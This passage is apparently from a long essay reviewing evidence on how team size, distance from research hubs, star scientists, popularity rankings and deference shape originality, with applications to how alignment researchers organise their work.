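For patents, Wu and colleagues found that disruption fell with team size when they used citations from applicants, but rose when they used citations from patent examiners. They reasonably preferred the applicants' citations, which are more likely to show what an invention built on, while examiners list technologies that compete with it. But displacing a competitor is also a kind of disruption, and it's not obvious that a measure should ignore it.

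For their software analysis, Wu and colleagues started with about 16 million projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They counted one project as citing another if one of its main contributors had copied the other's code while working on it. The resulting network had only 26,900 projects, and it would miss cases where a programmer built on an idea without copying any code. In addition, 69% of the software in the analysis had the highest possible disruption score. An alignment team that writes tools for testing models therefore can't learn much from these data about how many programmers it should have.

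### What team size tells an alignment organisation

An alignment organisation should give team size very little weight when predicting whether a project will be original. The two sides disagree about the direction of the effect, and the most thorough comparison of their methods found a difference too small to matter much. If four people can do a project well, the evidence gives no reason to add six more or cut the team to two to make the work more disruptive. It would be more sensible to base team size on the work. One person may be enough for a mathematical argument, while a large experiment on a new model may need people to write software, run the model and check the results.

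The studies also apply poorly to alignment research. Wu and colleagues found consistent exceptions to their pattern in engineering and computing, where researchers publish mainly at conferences, and their data included only journals. Much of alignment research is closer to computing than to the biology and medicine that made up most of Leibel and Bornmann's sample. An alignment forum post may list only one author even though ten colleagues commented on a draft, so author counts can misrepresent how many people shaped an idea.

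Team size is an even worse guide to insulation. Suppose Mara and Tom are a team of two who share an office with forty other alignment researchers, read the same forum every morning and need to renew their grant each year. They are fully exposed to other people's results, opinions and funding preferences. A company team of thirty that can't discuss its unpublished work with outsiders is, in some respects, better insulated. Outsiders can't comment on its latest experiments, though its employer's preferences can still influence it.

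Evans advises funding small and disconnected efforts, but his study tested only the effect of size. It counted the people on each project but did not measure how much contact they had with other teams. Ten small teams that all read the same papers and admire the same people might choose very similar projects. The simulations and experiments provide some support for keeping groups apart for a while, but they did this by limiting what people saw of others' work, which a group of any size can do.

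Wu and colleagues also have some evidence that small teams lose their advantage when they depend on funders. Among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged money from several large government agencies, those by small teams were no more disruptive than those by large ones. They suggest that reviewers may prefer safe proposals, that applicants may tailor proposals to reviewers, or that a team may feel bound to carry out the plan it was paid for. The comparison uses the original index and can't show which of these happened, or whether the agencies chose different kinds of projects. But if funding has this effect, a grantmaker that splits one large grant into ten small ones and judges all ten by the same standards may get less variety than it hoped for.

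The same thing can happen inside an organisation. If a director divides twelve researchers into three teams of four, but the teams still share a weekly meeting and need the same person's approval for every project, the researchers have about as much contact as before. To get three independent attempts at a problem, the director would have to let each team choose its own approach and keep its results to itself for a while. The teams would also need a date for comparing findings, so that they could use each other's discoveries or point out each other's mistakes.

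## Geographic distance and loss of contact with the field

A researcher who leaves San Francisco may lose touch with her collaborators, with other people in her field, or with the latest results, and each can happen without the others. If two collaborators move to Lisbon together, they still share an office but no longer run into other alignment researchers at lunch. If only one moves, she also loses daily contact with the other. In either case, she can read a new paper within an hour of its release. A researcher who stays in San Francisco but stops reading could know less about recent results than one who keeps reading in Lisbon.

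The evidence suggests that distance between collaborators does a little harm and that losing touch with new results does a lot. There is much less evidence about living far from a field's main cities.

### Distance between collaborators

Lin, Frey and Wu (2022), in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, studied 20 million papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patents from 1976 to 2020. They counted a paper or patent as disruptive if its disruption index was above zero. As the average distance between team members grew from zero to more than 600 km, the share of disruptive papers fell from 28% to 22%, and that of patents from 67% to 55%.

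Most of this gap seems to come from other differences between the teams. Lin and colleagues compared the same authors in onsite and remote teams, adjusting for field, period, team size, career age, mix of disciplines and how many collaborators the team members had in common. The share of disruptive papers was 20.4% for onsite teams and 19.5% for remote teams, and the share of disruptive patents was 58.2% and 56.5%. These figures count any team spread over two or more cities as remote, so they aren't exactly comparable with the figures for 600 km.

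Lin and colleagues think remote teams do worse because new ideas are hard to put into words. Early in a project, people may have only a vague sense of what they are looking for, and it helps to talk often and in person. Once they have agreed on an experiment, they can write down the steps and divide the work. Lin and colleagues tested this with 89,575 statements from journal papers describing who had done what. The same scientists helped conceive the research in 63% of their onsite papers but only 51% of their remote ones. Their part in performing the experiments hardly changed.

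Distance mattered most when one author had far more citations than the other. In onsite teams, two authors conceived the research together about 34% of the time, however much their citation counts differed. In remote teams, they did so 33% of the time when their citation counts were equal and 23% when one had 10,000 times as many as the other. A newcomer who joins a famous researcher's project from another continent may therefore end up running experiments that other people designed. Lin and colleagues note that the onsite figure may partly reflect students working with their supervisors.

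Causation could also run in reverse, from the kind of project to the distance between collaborators. A team that already knows what it wants to do might look for a distant laboratory with the right equipment, while a team with only a vague idea might stay in one room. Tracking the same scientists across projects doesn't rule this out, since one person can have both kinds of project.

The disruption index also tends to fall as reference lists get longer, and Lin and colleagues do not list the number of references among their controls. This could matter a good deal, because Huang and Xie found that the average score drops below zero, the cutoff Lin and colleagues used, at about 11 references. Nobody seems to have repeated their full analysis for remote teams.

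Yu, Rahwan and Jia (2025) provide a partial check in *Knowledge Independence Breeds Disruption but Limits Recognition*. They analysed 9.9 million papers and adjusted for the number of references, team size and other differences. More distant teams still had lower disruption scores, but an increase of one standard deviation in distance was associated with a score only 0.023 standard deviations lower. Their adjustment treats every extra reference alike, but the bias changes sharply with each reference in short lists and levels off in long ones, so some of it may remain. Lin and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured whether papers introduced new scientific concepts, which does not depend on citations. The effect is probably real, but too small to be the basis for deciding where to live.

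Yu and colleagues found that the independence of a paper's references from one another predicts disruption much more strongly than distance does. They measured independence by taking the share of references that cite nothing else on the list and subtracting the share that do. If Mara cites ten works and two of them cite others among the ten, her paper scores 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6. An increase of one standard deviation in independence went with a disruption score 0.28 standard deviations higher, about twelve times the figure for distance. Teams in one place tended to use more independent sources, which accounted for part of their advantage. If the relationship between independence and disruption is causal, a remote team could make up for the distance by reading work from several unconnected literatures.

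### Distance from the field's main cities

People also get ideas from colleagues they never write a paper with. In *Being Together in Place as a Catalyst for Scientific Advance*, Duede, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021) asked researchers in 15 fields to rate how much two randomly chosen references in one of their papers had influenced it, from 1 (very minor influence) to 5 (motivated the whole project). The most influential works came from a different department at the researcher's own institution. Works from the researcher's own department or from elsewhere in the same city had less influence.

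Duede and colleagues also used a language model to compare the titles and abstracts of each paper and its references. In every field, references less similar to the author's paper had more influence on average. This pattern was clearest for works from the author's institution. Sharing an institution multiplied the odds of a higher influence rating by about 8.6 if the two texts had no measured similarity, and by about 2.8 if they were as similar as possible. For works from other institutions, similarity made little difference, and the direction of the effect depended on the statistical model.

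Their explanation is that universities bring together people who do very different work, in seminars, committees and dining halls. Members of the same department meet too, but they have probably read the same things and have less new to tell one another. Knowing a work's author personally multiplied the odds of a higher rating by 1.8.

This is plausible, but the survey covered only works that people had cited. Mara might cite a dozen similar alignment papers because reviewers expect it. She has no reason to cite a colleague's paper on bird flocks unless it gave her an idea. Unusual references could therefore look more influential simply because people leave out the ones that didn't influence them. The ratings are also the authors' own, and a colleague can greatly influence someone's work without making it more original.

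If Duede and colleagues are right, an office full of alignment researchers is more like a department than a university. Mara might get more new ideas at a university where she eats lunch with statisticians and biologists than in a building where everyone reads the same forum. There are such universities in London and the Bay Area, so this is more a reason to choose different neighbours than to leave.

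The COVID-19 pandemic cut most scientists off from in-person contact at the same time. For *Loss of New Ideas* (2021), Gao, Yin and colleagues surveyed 6,982 faculty and lead researchers in the United States and Europe in January 2021. Those who hadn't worked on COVID reported starting 36% fewer new projects in 2020 than in 2019, although their working hours had fallen by only 5% and their new publications by 9%. The drop in new projects was similar across nearly all fields, including those that don't need laboratories, so closed laboratories can't be the whole explanation.

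However, the pandemic did more than keep colleagues apart. Women and parents of young children reported the largest falls, and Gao and colleagues mention stress as another possible cause. Scientists who worked on COVID lost in-person contact too, yet they started about as many projects as before, and the share of new partnerships on COVID papers rose by about 40%. People seem able to start projects together at a distance when they have an obvious and urgent problem. Alignment researchers also have an urgent problem, but they agree much less about what to do first.

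None of these studies followed researchers who moved away from a hub. Comparisons between countries are the closest substitute, but they are crude. Ke and colleagues found lasting differences in how often countries produce papers with unusual combinations of sources. The United States produced more than expected in every discipline. China became a leading producer only recently, and mainly in a few disciplines such as materials science, chemistry and computer science. Each country's results were similar for papers with and without foreign co-authors, so international collaboration doesn't seem to explain the differences.

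Packalen (2018, *Edge Factors*) analysed the text of more than 20 million biomedical publications to see which countries build on recent ideas. The United States and South Korea did so most, with many other places far behind. Researchers outside the leading countries may hear about new ideas later, or have fewer colleagues who know how to use them. But building on recent ideas is different from having new ones, and sometimes it just means following a fashion. Countries also differ in money, training and policy, so the study offers little evidence about how moving from London to Lisbon would affect a well-funded researcher.

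### When scientists lost access to new results

The best evidence on losing contact with results comes from the First World War. In 1914, the war divided most of the world's leading scientists into an Allied camp, which included Britain, France and later the United States, and a Central camp led by Germany and Austria-Hungary. Allied scientists then boycotted those from the Central countries until 1926. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) examines how this separation affected research.

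Library and conference records show how much contact scientists lost during and after World War I. Harvard librarians stamped each journal issue on arrival, and the stamps show that a leading German chemistry journal took about 26 days to arrive before the war, about 500 days in 1917, and still about 100 days in the early 1920s. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914 but only seven between 1915 and 1918. After the war, a boycott kept German scientists out of every international conference in 1919 and about half of those held in 1924 and 1925. Germany sent 70 delegates to the mathematicians' congress of 1912 and none to those of 1920 and 1924.

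Compared with references to research from home, the share of references to recent work from the other camp fell by about 85%. Scientists kept citing the other camp's prewar papers, so they probably had not seen the newer ones, rather than refusing to cite their enemies.

Iaria and colleagues compared fields that had depended on research from the other camp with fields that had not, because the war disrupted nearly everyone's work and comparing output before and after 1914 would not isolate the effect of losing foreign research. Before the war, 32% of American biochemists' citations to leading research went to work from the Central countries, mainly Germany, compared with 6% for American biologists. Both groups lived in the same country during the war, but the biochemists lost much more of what they had been reading.

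The method compares how much output changed in different fields. Suppose, using invented figures, that biologists went from 0.40 papers a year to 0.35, and biochemists from 0.45 to 0.25. The biologists' fall of 0.05 measures the war's effect on scientists in general, so the remaining 0.15 of the biochemists' fall of 0.20 is the effect of losing German research. The study's actual estimate for a field like American biochemistry is also 0.15 papers a year, a reduction of 33%. For Italian physicists, who had depended even more on research from the other camp, the estimated reduction was 55% compared with scientists who had relied only on leading research from home.

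Iaria and colleagues also measured new ideas by counting words that had never before appeared in the title of a paper in their data, such as "isotope", "hormone" and "superconductor". Scientists in a field like American biochemistry introduced 0.07 standard deviations fewer of these words a year than those in a field like American biology. This difference is larger than it sounds, because the average scientist introduced only one such word about every 24 years. The scientists who had relied on the other camp also introduced fewer words that later appeared in patents. Their chance of writing a paper that earned a Nobel Prize nomination fell from about one in a thousand each year before the war to almost zero.

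Access to the very best work mattered most. Scientists who had relied on the other camp's top 1% of research, measured by citations up to the present, lost about twice as much output as those who had relied on its top 3% or 5%. Mara could not use this finding to read only the best few papers, because Iaria and colleagues identified the top 1% with almost a century of hindsight. In 1916, nobody could have told a biochemist which German papers would prove to be the best. To find this month's best alignment papers, Mara would have to read widely herself or ask someone who does, and asking would expose her to that person's opinions.

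The most productive scientists did not make up for the loss with ideas of their own either. Those with above-median output before the war lost 5 to 15 times as much output as the others in absolute terms, though a smaller share of what they had been producing.

Iaria and colleagues checked whether other effects of the war could explain their results. They got similar results when they adjusted for deaths and for fighting in each country, left out chemists, who did the most weapons research, or counted only papers in journals from a scientist's own camp. They also searched more than 6,500 obituaries and found no sign that the affected scientists had died in unusual numbers. By 1927, German journals were reaching Harvard almost as fast as before the war, but the affected scientists' relative output had still not recovered by 1930. Missing a decade of results may have done lasting damage, or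 something else may have been holding back those fields.

### More different but less novel

The two camps' research also became less similar. Iaria and colleagues compared paper titles using a program that recognises related words, such as "manifold" and "topology". After 1914, a paper's similarity to the closest recent paper from the other camp fell by 0.47 standard deviations relative to its similarity to papers from home. Leaving out chemistry hardly changed this, so weapons research was probably not the main reason. Papers from neutral countries showed no such change.

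Isolation therefore made the camps' work more different, but the scientists who had lost the most contact introduced fewer new ideas. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to become original by reading less. If Mara stops following the field, her work will probably become less like her colleagues', but not necessarily more novel.

The study counted new words per scientist, not per paper. People who publish a third fewer papers have fewer chances to introduce a word, so each paper may have been as novel as before. The study also measured individual scientists' output, so it can't show whether science as a whole gained from having two camps on different paths. In Derex and Boyd's remedy game, groups benefited from separation because the pairs later met and combined their findings. The camps could have benefited in the same way after 1926.

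German physicists did much of the early work on quantum mechanics in 1925, during the boycott of German science that followed World War I. They still had some foreign contact. Niels Bohr, from neutral Denmark, had lectured at Göttingen in 1922 and discussed his latest theories with physicists there, including the young Werner Heisenberg. One case can't show that partial isolation helped, but it does show that a group that has lost most of its foreign contacts, but kept a few good ones, can still do very original work.

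The boycott is strong evidence against giving up other people's results, but much weaker evidence against moving away. In 1917, scientists waited over a year for journals from across the Atlantic, whereas today a researcher in Lisbon can read a preprint as soon as someone in San Francisco can. The comparison is more worrying for results that aren't public, because a researcher loses more by moving away when more of alignment's knowledge is shared through private drafts and conversations.

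### Working outside the Bay Area and London

Ford's interview-based account of the alignment community in the Bay Area and London is good testimony about how people there live, but it doesn't show how living there affects their ideas. No study seems to compare the originality of alignment researchers inside and outside these places, so the case for leaving has to combine evidence from other sciences, what people in the field say, and some guesswork.

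One argument for leaving is that it reduces exposure to opinions. If Mara's housemates, colleagues and grantmakers all know one another, she may hear at work and again at dinner that an idea is hopeless, and mistake the repetition for two independent judgements, as Assaad's simulated researchers did. But nobody has tested whether moving solves this problem. It may not help much if she still reads the forums every morning, and the opinions of leading researchers are especially likely to reach her wherever she lives.

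A better argument for moving away may be that it saves money. Suppose Mara has $120,000, which would cover one year of living in San Francisco or two in a cheaper city. With two years, she can try a method that may fail and still have time to use it if it works. She can also wait until she has something to show before asking a funder for more. This argument does not depend on any theory about groupthink, but a move to an equally expensive city would gain her no extra time.

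The disadvantages of distance are also uncertain. Remote teams appear slightly less disruptive, and their junior members do less to shape the research, but this evidence comes from other sciences and may partly reflect the kinds of projects that remote teams take on. The claim that knowing people personally makes it easier to assess them and share early work rests on what researchers such as Altair told Ford. Their accounts are credible because they were describing their own decisions, but they may be underestimating the strangers they never worked with. Distance probably also makes it harder to get jobs and grants, though this is an inference.

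Distance is likely to hurt newcomers most. An established researcher can move to Lisbon and still receive drafts, because people already trust her. Someone who has never met anyone in the field would have to earn that trust through public work alone, and might spend the first years on other people's technical tasks. Newcomers may therefore do better to start in a hub, perhaps through a programme such as MATS, and leave later, although by then they may have absorbed the views that distance was supposed to protect them from.

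A team could avoid some of these problems by moving together. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that collaborators should be in the same place while planning a project, and the experiments on group problem solving suggest that separate teams should not settle on a shared approach too early. Mara and Tom could therefore plan their project in one room in Lisbon, ideally at a university with people from other fields nearby, and keep reading what everyone else publishes. Once they had developed the idea enough to judge it for themselves, they could spend a few weeks in London showing it to people who might find mistakes in it.

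## The influence of leading scientists on a field's ideas

Wherever Mara lives, she will know what the best-known alignment researchers think, because other people repeat their arguments and use their terms. If researchers listen mostly to a few people, they might neglect good ideas that those people don't share. This is hard to test, since leading scientists tend to work in areas that would have done well anyway. To address this problem, a group of economists studied what happened to research areas when a leading scientist died early.

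### What happened when star scientists died

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, followed the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. Half died at 61 or younger. They belonged to a list of 12,935 elite scientists, about 5% of the profession, who had unusually large funding, many citations or patents, or major honours.

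For each paper that a star had led in the last five years of life, the economists used an algorithm from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, to find other papers on nearly the same subject. The algorithm compares keywords, titles and abstracts, and ignores who cites or works with whom. The economists treated each set of related papers as a small subfield, which gave them 3,076 subfields for the 452 stars. They compared these with 31,142 subfields of stars who had not died, matched on the journal, year, number of authors and citations of the star's paper, and on the star's age. They left out the stars' own papers, because the loss of those papers would have looked like a decline in the subfield.

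After a star's death, papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Co-authors had written about 11% of the papers, so in a subfield with 100 papers a year, they would publish about two fewer and everyone else about eight more. Total output rose by an estimated 5.2% relative to the comparison subfields, but this estimate was too uncertain to rule out no change. Both shifts grew over the following years. Before the deaths, the affected and comparison subfields had followed similar trends.

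The gain by others is better established than the co-authors' loss. NBER's *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2016), which summarizes an earlier version of the study, put the loss at about 40%, twice the published figure, but the gain at about the same 8%.

The extra papers tended to be highly cited. People who had never worked with the star published 38% more papers in the most cited 1% and 26% more in the next 4%, but no more in the least cited quarter. Some of these citations might have gone to the star's next paper if the star had lived, so they don't prove that the new work was better than what it replaced.

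Most of the additional authors were outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield, though few were new to science. They worked on its central questions but drew on work from outside it. Papers that cited nothing from the subfield increased by 14%, with no increase in papers that cited any of it. The newcomers also drew on more recent research. But they did not overturn the star's ideas. Using a version of the disruption index, Azoulay and colleagues found no sign that the new papers made earlier work in the subfield obsolete.

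The newcomers did not publish more in total either. They wrote more in the dead scientist's subfield and less in others, so science as a whole gained only if their new work was more valuable than the work it replaced.

### Why outsiders had stayed away

Few stars could have kept outsiders out by rejecting their grant applications and papers. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that review applications to the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, and only another three edited journals.

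Azoulay and colleagues concluded that outsiders did not want to compete with someone so eminent. Outside contributions rose by 13% after the deaths of the more cited half of the stars, but by only about 4% after the deaths of the less cited half. When the researchers split the stars by funding instead, the increases were 18% for the better funded group and 1% for the other.

The largest increases in outsiders' work after a star's death came in subfields where the star's research had been losing momentum. This suggests that stars' reputations deterred people even after the work behind them had slowed down. The pattern fits less well with a harmless explanation, in which outsiders kept away because the star was already answering the important questions well, and the star's death left good problems for them to take up.

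The effect also came mostly from stars who died relatively young, so old scientists clinging to old ideas cannot fully explain it. Age may still matter in other ways. The University of Chicago's *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* reports that as the average age of a team or field rises, its ideas age too, and younger scientists face pressure to adopt older ones. The research also looked at the end of mandatory retirement in American universities in 1994, which made the scientific workforce age faster.

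After a star died, outside contributions rose more in some subfields than in others. Among the more cited stars, they rose by 22% where papers had been on relatively varied subjects, but by 7% where they had been closely alike. They rose by 14% where authors had worked with many different people and by 7% where the same people kept working together. They rose by 19% where the star's former co-authors held a small share of the subfield's funding and by 9% where they held a large share. There was no clear increase where more of these co-authors had sat on grant panels.

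These comparisons show where outsiders arrived, but not why. Tight-knit subfields may differ from others in many ways, and several of the differences in outsiders' arrival could be due to chance. But those differences all point in the same direction, so a leading scientist's friends can probably keep a field closed without the scientist's help.

An earlier version of the paper by Azoulay and colleagues ended with the view that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long". The published version is more careful. It says that gatekeeping could help a young field, because people who share assumptions and methods can build on one another's work. It also says that the chance to lead a field may encourage scientists to take risks. Both points seem reasonable, and the first applies to alignment, which has not yet settled on its methods.

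### Are a star's followers less original?

Star scientists influence people who come close to them differently from outsiders who stay away. In *Don't follow the leader*, Kelty, Baten and colleagues (2023) studied the first group in physics. They collected 250,628 abstracts from American Physical Society journals and identified 303 stars, the top 0.1% of authors by h-index. They then compared scientists who often cited or collaborated with these stars to those who rarely did.

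Among the people who cited a given star scientist, the 10% who did so most often wrote papers that received about 40% more citations than papers by the half who did so least often. Their papers were also about 8% more similar to one another in subject. This could be because a star's followers crowd into the same topics, or because people who already work on the same topic cite its leading expert.

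Kelty and colleagues also measured each paper's innovation by counting the pairs of terms it was the first to combine. Their account of the result is inconsistent. They report lower innovation among scientists connected to stars in the abstract, but say in the introduction that these scientists' work was no more innovative than anyone else's. When they compare groups, they describe a gap of around 15% without making clear which group was more innovative, then call the closest followers "modestly more innovative". The results for individual authors are clearer. Scientists who cited stars more often were about as innovative as others across all their papers, but less innovative in the papers they wrote without a star.

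Removing papers written with famous scientists may be unfair. If Mara spends her best year on a project with a famous physicist and two spare weekends on a paper of her own, only her own paper remains. It will probably look worse than the main project of someone who has never met a famous scientist, but that doesn't mean the physicist made her less original.

In *Independent Thinkers and Scientific Progress*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Plonka (2024) repeated the analysis on 718,355 computer science papers. Researchers connected to stars were less innovative even when the papers they wrote with stars were included. Including them avoids the problem of the missing papers, and computer science is closer to alignment than physics is. But Plonka used a random tenth of the available papers, so a pair of terms that looked new may already have appeared in a paper outside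 the sample.

Kelty and colleagues also compared two kinds of young physicist. "Early collaborators" had written at least half of their papers with stars in their first five years. "Early innovators" had neither worked with stars nor cited them, and were in the top 10% for innovation over the same period. The early innovators remained more innovative for the rest of their careers. However, they had been selected for being innovative, so this shows only that innovative people tend to stay that way. A fairer test would take young scientists who began with equally unusual work and compare those who later joined a star with those who didn't.

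Star physicists scored about ten times as high on innovation as other physicists. In Plonka's computer science papers, stars scored a little over twice as high as others. Scores rose with the number of papers a person had written, and stars write many papers, so talent may not explain the whole gap. But the most prominent scientists still seem to produce many of a field's new combinations of ideas, so someone who avoided reading them in order to be original would miss some of the most original work.

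### Ideas from distant fields

The outsiders who moved into a subfield after its star scientist died brought ideas from elsewhere, and other evidence suggests that this is a common source of influential work. Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, analysed about 20 million biomedical papers, half a million physics papers and 6.5 million patents. They measured how far each paper's journal was from the journals in which its authors had published before. The distance would be large, for example, for a statistician who solves a problem for cancer researchers and publishes the solution in a cancer journal.

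About 35% of the biomedical papers that had travelled furthest were among the most cited 10%, which is 3.5 times the rate for a random paper. Teams that mixed unusual backgrounds and individuals with unusually varied careers also did better than average, but by less. The link with distance was even stronger in physics. It did not appear in patents, perhaps because crossing between fields is so common among inventors.

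However, Shi and Evans could study only published papers. Suppose 100 statisticians try to solve problems in cancer research, ten get a paper into a cancer journal, and three or four of those papers become hits. Suppose 100 cancer researchers also try, 50 publish, and five have hits. A much larger share of the statisticians' published papers are hits, but a cancer researcher who tried was more likely to produce one. Shi and Evans say that their findings don't establish that crossing fields causes breakthroughs.

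However, *The pivot penalty in research* (2025) reports that researchers who change areas face a substantial penalty, whatever their field, career stage or funding, including those who turned to COVID-19 during the pandemic. The two findings may be compatible. A statistician who publishes in a cancer journal is still doing statistics, whereas one who gives up statistics to become a cancer biologist has to compete without the skills that made her useful. If so, an alignment researcher who wants ideas from economics might do better to work with an economist than to switch fields.

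New directions may also come from joining subjects that nobody has connected. Lin, Evans and Wu (2021), in *New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord*, found that 61% of papers citing mostly unusual combinations of journals were disruptive, compared with 36% of conventional papers. A paper's disruption score typically took about ten years to settle. The "disconnection" in the title is between the sources a paper cites, and does not mean that its authors worked alone. Someone who reads two unrelated literatures is, if anything, less insulated from other people's results than someone who reads one.

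Their evidence is also weaker than the two percentages suggest. Across all the papers, the correlation between conventional sources and low disruption was only 0.05 in size, and Li and colleagues later found the opposite relationship. The sign of such a small correlation can easily depend on which papers a study includes and how it handles long reference lists.

Lin, Evans and Wu suggest that scientists rarely start a new direction by arguing against the established view, and that ignoring old arguments works better than disputing them. They did not test this directly, since citations don't show whether an author agrees with a source. But it fits the behaviour of the outsiders in the star deaths study, who worked on the same questions without building on the subfield's earlier papers. If Mara spends a year refuting a famous researcher's argument, she still has to use his definitions and answer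 his questions, so she may win the argument without having any new ideas.

Beginners may be less influenced by old arguments because they don't know them yet. *Beginner's Charm* (Kamal and Baten, 2025) found in 28 million articles that teams with a larger share of first-time authors produced more disruptive work and drew on broader and less standard sources. This is only an association, and projects that suit beginners may differ from others. But it gives some reason to worry if a field's newcomers quickly learn to see its problems as their seniors do.

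### Status and deference in alignment

Nobody seems to have studied how the loss of a leading figure affects alignment research, and the field is probably too small and too young for a study like the one that covered 452 deaths. It is therefore a matter of judgement whether alignment's leading figures discourage outsiders more or less than eminent biologists do.

The effect may be stronger in alignment. Few of the star scientists who died had direct control over grants or journals, whereas some prominent alignment researchers run organisations, mentor newcomers or have close personal ties to people at the largest funder. The field's friendships and shared offices also make it resemble the tight-knit subfields that outsiders were slower to enter. But several of alignment's leading figures openly disagree, so a newcomer who rejects one person's assumptions can often find another who shares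 hers. The field is also growing fast, which gives outsiders more opportunities to join without waiting for anyone to leave.

A leading researcher's status can influence other researchers even if nobody rejects their work. Suppose Mara thinks a well-known researcher has made a simple mistake. She may decide he must be right and she has misunderstood him. Or she may look for a more complicated version of the mistake, because it feels rude to say that someone so respected has missed something obvious. Either way, she stops thinking clearly about the original error. She may also start choosing projects she could defend in his terms, which are usually harder for her to think in than her own.

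This kind of deference is hard to see from outside. If Mara publishes a paper within the famous researcher's framework, readers can't tell whether she found the framework convincing or just thought it would make people more likely to consider her work. If ten other people do the same, the framework appears to have eleven supporters who have examined it, and the next newcomer has even more reason to accept it.

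A community's shared values can make such errors harder to correct. Organisations often prefer, with good reason, to hire people who agree with their goals. A team that had to debate at every meeting whether advanced AI is dangerous would get little else done. But people who share goals often share assumptions too, including some they have never noticed. They may also trust one another more than they trust outside experts, so an outsider's criticism is considered only if somebody inside finds it plausible. And where people admire intelligence, a junior researcher puzzled by a senior colleague's decision may keep quiet because asking could make her look slow.

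This argument explains how errors could persist but doesn't show how often they do. A group with very similar values can still disagree strongly about methods, as alignment researchers often do. Better evidence would be how long the field took to notice particular mistakes, and whether outsiders had pointed them out earlier.

Deference is sometimes sensible. A newcomer who disagrees with an experienced researcher about whether an experiment is feasible will usually be wrong, and she could save months by accepting the researcher's advice. Deferring is riskier when they disagree about whether a method will work on future systems, because the experienced researcher has not seen those systems either. The newcomer might therefore accept a senior colleague's view on how to train a model but form her own view on whether the training solves an important problem.

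### The example of interpretability

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, shows how hard it is to tell deference from good judgement. One of its most popular tools has been the sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, some of which people can recognise, such as one that responds to mentions of a particular city. Anthropic published influential work with the method in 2023, and many other researchers took it up.

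In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published disappointing results from using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful requests. The team had released a large free collection of sparse autoencoders the year before. A much simpler method, which looks for a single pattern in the model's internal activity, did better on kinds of requests that were not in its training data. The team decided to put less work into improving sparse autoencoders but continued other interpretability research.

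Sparse autoencoders had looked promising for good reasons. Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, and the method produced features that were much easier to understand. Researchers who had never heard of Anthropic might have been just as interested if they had seen the same results. One could still see this as herding, because a respected company made the method fashionable and others spent a year or more on it before anyone checked properly whether it beat a simple alternative. Failure at one task does not show that the method is useless for others, such as finding problems that nobody knew to look for.

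The number of people who took up the method can't show which explanation is right, because both predict that many would. It would help to know why they chose it. If most had read the results and could say what would change their minds, they were responding reasonably to evidence. If most expected the topic to impress mentors and employers, their choice was closer to herding, even if the method later proved useful. Early comparisons with simpler methods would also suggest a response to evidence, since people who adopt an idea for its prestige have little reason to test it against a dull alternative.

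The correction came from a prominent team at a large company, so leading researchers don't always protect their ideas until outsiders replace them. A well-known team can safely publish a negative result, and other people will notice it. But the same influence can lead people to abandon a method too quickly. Someone who dropped sparse autoencoders in April 2025 only because Google DeepMind had done so was deferring just as much as someone who had taken them up only because Anthropic had. To avoid both mistakes, a researcher would have needed to read the negative results and ask whether her project resembled the task on which the method had failed.

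## Online attention and shared AI tools

Researchers who dropped sparse autoencoders because of Google DeepMind knew whose judgement they were following. Often, though, no particular person decides what a researcher reads or thinks about. A website ranks a post highly because other people voted for it, or a researcher gets an idea from an AI model that has given the same idea to many others. Ranked lists and AI models can show a whole field the same material, including people who live far from their colleagues and aren't impressed by famous names.

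### When people can see what is popular

A forum reader who sees one post with 150 votes and another with six will probably read the first. The best-known study of what happens when thousands of people choose this way used music. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports two experiments in which 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some people saw only the names of the songs and bands, while the rest also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. Salganik and colleagues randomly split this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero, so they could compare how popular the same songs became in each.

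In all eight worlds, the gap between popular and unpopular songs was wider than among people who chose independently. Success was also harder to predict, because a song's share of the downloads varied a lot between worlds. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among the independent listeners. By that measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

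In the first experiment, songs appeared in a random order. In the second, people who could see the download counts also saw the songs listed from most to least downloaded, and both effects were stronger. The ranked list is closer to how most forums and feeds work, though some people may have just clicked on whatever was at the top. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, reversed the true popularity figures. The false popularity became real over time for most songs, but not for the market as a whole.

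The effect could be weaker for research than for music, because readers can check an argument and have more reason to care whether it is right. But a research idea is harder to judge in three minutes than a song, so early votes could matter more. If the result applies to research, the most popular alignment post of the month is probably decent, but several others could easily have ranked first instead. A newcomer who chooses a topic because it keeps appearing at the top of the list would be guided partly by luck.

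Seeing other people's opinions can also make a group agree more without making it more accurate. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles in groups of twelve, answered each question five times and earned money for getting close to the truth. For two questions they learned nothing about the others' answers, for two they saw the group's average after each round, and for two they saw everyone's answers.

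When students could see other answers, their own moved much closer together, but the group's error did not fall significantly. They also became more confident. A piece of arithmetic shows how this can happen:

(average guess − truth)² = average of (guess − truth)² − average of (guess − average guess)²

The left side is the squared error of the group's average guess, and the right side is the average squared error of the individual guesses minus their variance. Suppose the true answer is 100 and three people guess 60, 80 and 130. Their average is 90, so the group's squared error is 100, which is the individuals' average squared error of 967 minus the variance of 867. After they see one another's answers, they guess 85, 90 and 95. Everyone is now closer to the truth, but the average is still 90 and the group's squared error is still 100. The range of guesses also no longer includes the true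 answer, so an outsider who saw such close agreement would probably be misled.

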